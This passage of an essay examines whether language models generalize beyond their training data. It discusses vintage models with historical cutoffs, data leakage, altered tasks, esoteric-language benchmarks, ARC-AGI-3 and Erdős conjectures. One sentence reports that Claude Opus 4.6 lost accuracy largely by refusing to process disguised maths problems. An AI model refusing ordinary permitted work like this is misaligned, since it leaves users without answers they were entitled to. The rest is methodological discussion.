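Luo and colleagues traced one kind of leak to library catalogs, which often date a journal by the year it began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore pass a filter for texts from before 1914. An early version of TypewriterLM had learned that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The later version had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, likely from a series on the mineral resources of the United States that started in 1882.

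Knowing about Roosevelt doesn't help a model write Python, but misdated programming manuals could. If one token in 100,000 of talkie's corpus came from such manuals, the corpus would contain 2.6 million tokens of material the cutoff was supposed to exclude. Such a leak could also produce the slow improvement with scale, because larger models learn more from rare text. Outsiders can't check for one because the developers released the model without its training data. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) hoped they would publish the data later. Luo and colleagues did release their corpus, so anyone can search it for code.

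### Checking a cutoff with 2,344 events

TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. To measure leakage in it and in other historical models, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 dated events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Their first measure is how surprising a model finds the description and year of an event:

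surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Bits per byte measures how improbable a text is under a model, and a byte is roughly one letter of English. A 100-letter description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2 bits per byte. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 on descriptions of events before its training cutoff and 1.60 on descriptions of later ones. The gap suggests that its training data mostly exclude text from after the cutoff. However, a few leaked events would barely change the average, and part of the gap may arise because descriptions of later events contain more unfamiliar words.

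The second measure is recall. Luo and colleagues described each event to the model and asked what it was and when it happened. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers, and the researchers used only the 1,744 events that this model itself could identify. An answer passed the lenient criterion if it added something correct to the description:

| Model after post-training | Cutoff | Earlier events | Later events |
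|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

If talkie's corpus covered later events as well as it covered earlier ones, the model should have given some correct information about 546 of the 1,025 later events, but it did so for only about 9. Leaks are therefore rare in talkie. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, which recall so little of their training text that they could have been trained on a good deal of later text without their answers showing it. TypewriterLM met the strict criterion, which also required the right year, for only 6.2 percent of events before its own cutoff.

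This test also covers only history, so a model would pass it if its corpus contained a misdated programming manual but no later history. Before a programming test, researchers should search the corpus for code and check that the model assigns ordinary Python as low a probability as expected of a model that has never seen code. Contamination with code is a real possibility, since Luo and colleagues had to delete web addresses and fragments of HTML, the code behind web pages, that had got into their files during processing.

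The style of a model's writing is a poor test for leaks, because a training cutoff doesn't teach a model to tell earlier years apart. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions as a writer of a given year would. Talkie's answers read, on average, as if they were written about 13 years after the given year. Underwood and colleagues suggest that talkie's corpus probably contains more text from its later decades, which is a simpler explanation than contamination.

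### Modern teachers

Post-training can introduce modern influences into a model trained only on old text. Levine and colleagues began post-training talkie with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after post-training.

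Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Its training answers could contain only words from the historical passage they were based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the", and a program rejected any others. Claude still wrote some of the questions. Researchers can exclude modern teaching altogether by testing a base model, which has had no post-training, but it may fail because it hasn't been trained to answer questions. Under the strict criterion, talkie recalled 2.9 percent of earlier events before post-training and 34.5 percent after.

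In one experiment, a developer deliberately gave talkie modern training data by fine-tuning it on 100,000 step-by-step records of software repairs. The resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, fixed 4.5 percent of 446 bugs in existing software. The web-trained twin, *talkie-web-coder*, fixed 5.8 percent after similar fine-tuning. These repairs take several steps and are far more complex than one-line functions, but the fine-tuning supplied plenty of material of the same kind, so the result fits the same-domain version of the claim. It also suggests that web pretraining added little to the twin's ability to fix bugs, although both scores are so low that a real difference might not show.

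### Results that would refute each version

Vintage models could test all four versions of the coverage claim if researchers set the criteria beforehand and the corpus contained no leaks relevant to the version being tested.

| Version | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Near-copy | A score clearly above chance on questions written after the cutoff, with no close match in the prompt |
| Same-task | Working programs for problems that have no equivalent in the old texts or the prompt |
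| Same-domain | Working programs of several steps, when the prompt explains the language but contains no sample programs |
| Same-method | Correct use of a method that nobody published before the cutoff and the prompt doesn't reveal |

Talkie's score on ARC-Easy would meet the first condition if a search of the corpus found no near-copies. None of its published programs meets the second or third condition. Adding two inputs is a problem found in old arithmetic books, and the other solutions were close to examples in the prompt.

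A convincing test might use 100 problems that each require at least five steps, such as finding the longest gap between consecutive dates in an unsorted list. If the defender allows sample programs in the prompt, none of them should sort anything or compare gaps. A program that only copies and edits the samples would provide the baseline. If it solved none of the problems and a vintage model solved 20, that would be strong evidence against the same-domain version, even with the prompt counted as data. If the vintage model also solved none, the claim would stand, but we would learn little unless a model of the same size trained on clean modern text without code could solve some.

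Talkie may be too small. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, the project's page still described the larger model as a plan. Underwood and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version in a study they published that month.

### A model from 1911 and general relativity

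The last row of the table is the hardest to satisfy, because it requires a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science.

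Zahavy (2026), also of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack what this takes, a mechanism for coming up with new explanatory hypotheses. They are good at induction, or finding patterns in data, and increasingly good at deduction. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had very few observations to generalize from. His view makes a risky prediction, because a clean rediscovery of the theory by a model trained only on earlier text would count heavily against it.

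It is less clear whether this would refute the same-method version. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A defender can say that the model only combined methods already in its data. To make this reply refutable, the defender would have to name in advance a step that no combination of the old material can supply, such as the equations that relate the curvature of space and time to matter.

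Special relativity would be an even easier case for a defender of the claim. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz had already proposed that objects shorten as they move through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Lorentz's theory is in the training data of *GPT-1905*, a 3.29-billion-parameter model with a cutoff just before Einstein's paper. If the model proposed that moving objects shorten, it could be repeating Lorentz. A rediscovery would require giving up the ether and deriving the effect from Einstein's principles or equivalent ones.

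A numerical prediction would help to distinguish the new theory from what was already in print. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity gives about 1.75, which astronomers set out to check at the 1919 eclipse. A model that gave the smaller number could have taken it from his paper. The larger number would be much better evidence, provided the model derived it from its own equations and nobody had selected that answer from many attempts. The unexplained part of Mercury's motion, 43 seconds of arc per century, would be a worse test because astronomers had published that figure long before 1911.

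The person who writes the prompt can also give away the answer. Einstein had to work out which of the many puzzles in physics mattered. If a researcher who knows the answer gives the model only Mercury's orbit and the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, the researcher has already done much of that selection.

The developer of GPT-1900 has tried something similar with other discoveries. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a version of the model that was trained further, with rewards for explaining why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for experiments such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test. But it was trained on the same kind of contradiction, and rewards chosen with hindsight can steer a model toward the modern answer. Its base model also appears to be the one that, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900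 Only)*, "includes some post-1900 data". The developer has since trained a cleaner version.

We would learn almost nothing from a small vintage model's failure to find general relativity, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. Less famous inventions would make a better test. Levine and colleagues mention Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. A researcher could take several hundred patents from the decade after the cutoff, give a model only the problem each one solves, and have engineers compare its proposals with the patents without knowing which model wrote them. Some of these inventions will be obvious combinations of older ones, and a model should find those first. If the same-method version of the claim is right, the model will find none whose essential method was new. The engineers would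 have to identify those inventions before seeing any proposals.

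## New tasks for models whose training data are closed

Until developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose what Mossel asks for, outside researchers who study their strongest models can control only the task. They can choose a task that the training data are unlikely to contain, but they have to argue that it is new without seeing those data.

### Addition in base 9

One method is to change a rule in a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition, which they also set in base 9. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, you start with 7 + 5, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well in both bases.

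GPT-4 did not. The researchers told it to reason step by step, and these were its scores:

| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding the instructions explains only a small part of the drop, because GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9. Familiarity with the base explains more of it. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Without examples, GPT-4 did better in 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10 and base 16 needs six extra digits.

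Copying could explain correct answers to two-digit sums in base 9, since there are only 5,184 ordered pairs of such numbers and a corpus could contain all their sums. But there are 34 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 14.6 percent of those sums right without examples. The near-copy version could explain this only if the training data contained millions of sums in a base that few people use. Textbooks explain number bases, however, so the training data could have included the method, and Wu and colleagues say they never meant to guarantee that their altered tasks were absent from the data. The test could therefore count against the near-copy version, but not the same-method version.

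More recent models cope much better with some alterations. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, while two smaller open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but the study attributes this to refusals to process the altered prompts rather than failures of reasoning.

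The steady scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini are weaker evidence against the coverage claim than they seem. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 contests, and disguising their text didn't change their answers. A model could undo the disguise and then recall a published solution.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) put false facts into database tables and asked models questions about them. When GPT-5.4-Mini only had to look up one cell, it did as well as with the true tables, so it was not just recalling facts it had read elsewhere. The false facts lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harder questions and by 19 on the hardest. This suggests that models fall back on familiar knowledge when the reasoning gets harder.

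A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model had relied on similar training data. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although the correct answers stayed the same. It concludes that benchmark scores partly depend on wording. But red herrings also mislead students, and we don't usually infer that they had memorized the original problems.

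If a model does well on altered tasks, a defender of the coverage claim can reply that the model's developer trained it on them. That reply is plausible for models trained after a study of the tasks has appeared, because anyone can then read about the alterations, and a short program can generate any number of examples, such as sums in base 9. Researchers therefore need to keep inventing new alterations.

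### Problems that nobody has published

Researchers can also write new problems of a familiar kind. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set in the same style. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems.

The gap suggests that those models benefited from seeing the old problems or close variants, but its size limits how much of their scores this exposure can explain. If the gap is in percentage points, a model that solved 80 percent of the old problems would still solve at least 72 percent of the new ones. Guessing would solve almost none, because the answers are numbers. The near-copy version of the claim predicts a much larger fall. The result is weaker evidence against the same-task version, because a new problem about apples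 may need the same steps as an old one about pears.

Another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, keeps adding new programming problems, so testers can limit a test to those published after a model's knowledge cutoff. But a new problem may be equivalent to an older one. The search of Olmo 3's training data found semantic duplicates of three quarters of the competition problems. A good score on problems published after the cutoff therefore refutes the near-copy version of the claim, but it refutes the same-task version only if somebody has looked for older equivalents and found none.

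The First Proof project uses harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, explain that mathematicians supplied the problems from their own research. The mathematicians had already found short proofs but had never published them or posted them online. In the second round, the organizers gave ten problems to four AI systems, and 30 expert referees judged the resulting 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that received a passing grade.

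That figure combines the best results of four systems, so no single system necessarily solved all seven problems. Still, neither the near-copy nor the same-task version of the claim can easily explain the successes. A mathematician who proves something for her own purposes may not know that someone else already has, so a defender of the claim could look for an older theorem, perhaps in a neighboring field, from which one of the results follows. But the defender would have to find that theorem, not just suggest that it might exist.

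### More combinations than a corpus can hold

A researcher who can't search a corpus may still be able to show that it is too small to cover every version of a task. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked models to write a few sentences on a randomly chosen topic, illustrating several randomly chosen skills at once, such as metaphor or a particular form of argument. One request was for three sentences about dueling that combined self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote a duelist's boast that his victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

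With 100 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

Multiplying by 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion possible requests. Yu and colleagues had 101 skills, which makes 7.9 billion.

The topics also have to be rare, because 10 trillion words of text would contain 200 billion passages of 50 words, far more than the 7.5 billion combinations. Yu and colleagues chose topics whose names make up about one word in a million, so 10 trillion words would mention each topic about 10 million times and all 100 about a billion times. Suppose every mention came in a passage that illustrated five of the skills, and no two passages illustrated the same five on the same topic. The text would still cover only about 13 percent of the combinations. Real text would cover far fewer, because passages seldom illustrate five of these skills within a few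 sentences.

Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination that was not in its training data. This can be estimated without seeing the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 12 of 100 random requests, and its training data could contain examples for at most 8 of those requests. Even if the model succeeded on all 8, its other 4 successes, a third of the 12, would be new. With six skills, the researchers thought that most of GPT-4's correct answers were new. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time. GPT-4 and a LLaMA-2 model did most of the grading, with human spot checks, so GPT-4 partly graded its own answers.

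This is evidence against the same-task version, if the task is to combine those five skills on that topic. A defender could reply that the model may have joined familiar parts, with two skills in one sentence and three in the next. There are only 495,000 combinations of two skills and a topic, so a corpus could contain examples of many of them. But the defender would then be giving up the same-task version, because the model would have joined the parts sensibly without an example of the whole. The result could not have refuted the same-method version, because Yu and colleagues chose skills listed in Wikipedia so that every model would know them.

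Chess allows far more combinations, with about 10⁴³ possible positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the first set had appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the second set by playing ten random moves for each side, and the third by placing pieces on the board at random. They used a strong chess program to judge the models' moves.

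All the models played worse in less familiar positions. When the pieces were placed randomly, GPT models that answered with little or no reasoning did no better than a program that chose legal moves at random. The coverage claim predicts this result, and the test could have contradicted it. The models also made many more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, although a knight moves the same way wherever it stands. This counts against the view that they had learned the rules as a general procedure.

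The comparison with random play is somewhat unfair to the models, though. The researchers scored an illegal move as badly as losing the game, and the random program never made one. A model could therefore choose better than chance among legal moves and still have the same average score as the random program. Randomly placed pieces may also put the player in check more often, which makes most moves illegal. GPT-5 played better when it reasoned for longer, although each token of reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions. These results support the coverage claim more strongly for quick answers than for answers that follow long reasoning.

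### Programming in languages that few people use

Sharma and Chopra wanted a setting that was rare in the training data and that developers had no commercial reason to add. They chose five esoteric programming languages, which programmers invented as curiosities, and wrote 80 problems that range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the documentation for each language. In some runs they also saw solved examples or could correct their programs after seeing the errors. A program had to pass all six of its tests to count as correct. The table gives the best score in each language:

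| Language | GitHub repositories tagged with it | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The same-domain version of the claim passed this test. The models wrote working programs for only a few of the problems, and success on most of them would have counted heavily against the claim. The few successes don't refute it, because the web has some programs in each language. It may also have near-copies of solutions to some of the easiest problems, such as reading a line and printing it again.

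These languages are also very hard to use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of numbers and add or subtract 1. To print the letter A, a program first has to count up to 65. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, and their results suggest that this difficulty affected the scores. The best score was in Befunge-98, which has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace, while no model solved anything in Whitespace. If scarcity alone explained the failures, we would expect the scores to follow the number of repositories more closely.

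A better test would use a language that is unfamiliar but no harder than Python. Wu and colleagues invented one called ThonPy, which differs from Python only in numbering the items of a list from 1 instead of 0. On 53 problems where this difference matters, GPT-4's first attempt was correct 82.5 percent of the time in Python and 40.5 percent in ThonPy. Unfamiliarity therefore roughly halved its score. Its correct ThonPy answers are only weak evidence against the near-copy version, because a model could recall a Python solution and shift the item numbers by one. Repeating the test with current models and larger changes to the language would be more informative about generalization than another score in Whitespace.

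Future successes on EsoLang-Bench will also be harder to interpret. Developers had little reason to train models on Unlambda before the benchmark existed, but now they can advertise a high score. A computer can check programs automatically, so developers could produce plenty of practice material. A defender of the coverage claim could then attribute a higher score to that practice, and outsiders could not check whether that was true.

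### Games without instructions

This problem already affects ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles. The games come without instructions, so the player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them.

Pleiss and colleagues note that leading models scored below 1 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that test, the model could keep only the notes it chose to write for itself. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent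 of the levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for promoting the higher score. The difference between the scores matters for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but much less for the coverage claim. Preserving a model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about a game that it hasn't worked out itself, and even 62.7 percent is far too high to be luck.

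Astra's notes are also evidence that it worked out the rules as it played. It recorded objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2". If the unpublished games were new to it, the scores refute the near-copy version and count strongly against the same-task version.

The defender's best reply is that OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public, so a developer could copy their format, generate thousands of variants and reward the model for winning. Testing a closed model also means sending the unpublished games to its developer's computers, so those games are not completely secret. ARC Prize's report leaves open whether OpenAI used such practice games. If it did, both the same-domain version and Chollet's view that developers have to cover the range of likely queries densely can explain the result. Otherwise, the same-domain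 version has to rely on some other source of similar games, such as descriptions and code of ordinary puzzle games.

OpenAI could help settle this by disclosing Astra's training data. Otherwise, an independent designer could build interactive tasks with a different interface and different kinds of rules, and give them to Astra and older models at the same time. Astra's lead should shrink considerably on these tasks if its gain came mostly from practice with ARC-like games. If the lead stayed about as large, practice with that format would be a poor explanation.

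### Erdős problems and forgotten papers

An unsolved mathematical problem should have no solution in any corpus, but sometimes a problem that people call unsolved has already been solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Bloom runs a website that lists them. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers. It may have found them by searching the web rather than in its training data, but either way the answers can be explained without generalization, so the near-copy version of the claim holds for these ten problems.

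A search before the announcement could have prevented the mistake. For each problem, a specialist could have checked the papers that cite Erdős's original question, searched under the problem's other names and asked people who work on it. GPT-5 was evidently good at such searches, so the researchers could also have asked it to look for existing solutions before claiming new ones.

They would also have needed a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as an existing solution. For example, they could count an earlier paper as a solution if a specialist can derive the answer from it in one page. They could then run the model without internet access and, if it produced a proof, search the literature again for the proof's main steps. This second search would be easier because they would know what to look for. If they again found nothing, the near-copy and same-task versions of the claim would have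 failed for that problem by the agreed rule, though someone could later find an earlier solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids several weaknesses of such announcements. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026 and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Many had received decades of attention, which makes a forgotten solution less likely. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It has no internet access, receives no hints from humans, and is limited to $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. The benchmark's results include failures as well as successes.

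A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. These attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

One of the three, dating from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem on Bloom's list. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n members can't be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 0.5 for the doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, ... and about 0.22 for the best earlier construction. Astra proved that it can be as small as you like, so the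 conjecture is false.

It is hard to see how Astra could have copied these results. If it had been reproducing a forgotten proof, we would expect the same argument each time. It settled two of the conjectures within the benchmark's budget, one in all six attempts and the other in all four, and Adamczewski and Bloom think it used three distinct arguments for each. They stress, however, that their comparison was superficial, and the two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture do seem essentially the same. To explain Astra's successes, anyone who still holds the same-task version would have to find earlier papers that settle all five conjectures.

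The same-method version of the claim is much easier to defend. Adamczewski and Bloom write that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture uses linear algebra, a standard subject for mathematics students. Astra could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers during the test, so some of the methods may have come from there rather than from its training data.

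The 66 conjectures that Astra failed to settle within the budget provide little evidence about coverage, because specialists have failed for decades to settle most of them, and a model can find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean.

### Naming the methods in advance

In each of these designs, if the model succeeds, a defender of the claim has to retreat from saying that the training data cover the same task to saying that they cover the same method. The defender can point out that textbooks explain number bases, Wikipedia describes the rhetorical skills, and journals contain the linear algebra. This may be right about the data, but the defender could have made the same reply whichever tasks the model had solved.

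The reply also leaves out most of what the model had to do. If mathematicians had only 100 methods and a proof needed five of them, there would be about 75 million ways to choose the five, as in the calculation for Skill-Mix. The model would also have to put them in the right order and adapt them to the problem. If the same-method version allows any combination of known methods, it hardly differs from the generalization claim on these tasks.

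The same-method version is refutable only if its defender lists the methods before a model solves the problem. A defender could do this now, since 63 of the 68 Erdős conjectures were still open after all of Epoch AI's attempts. For one of these, the defender would name specific theorems and techniques that could lead to a solution, and predict that any model's proof will use only those. "Linear algebra" would be too broad an entry, because it includes thousands of results. If a model later settled the conjecture, specialists who had not seen the list would write down the essential steps of its proof. An essential step that was neither on the list nor in the earlier literature would count against the same-method version.

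ARC Prize could run a similar test with games. A defender of the claim would list the kinds of rules found in existing puzzle games, and a designer would then build games around a rule that isn't on the list. If the claim is true, models should fail at those games, however well they play the others.
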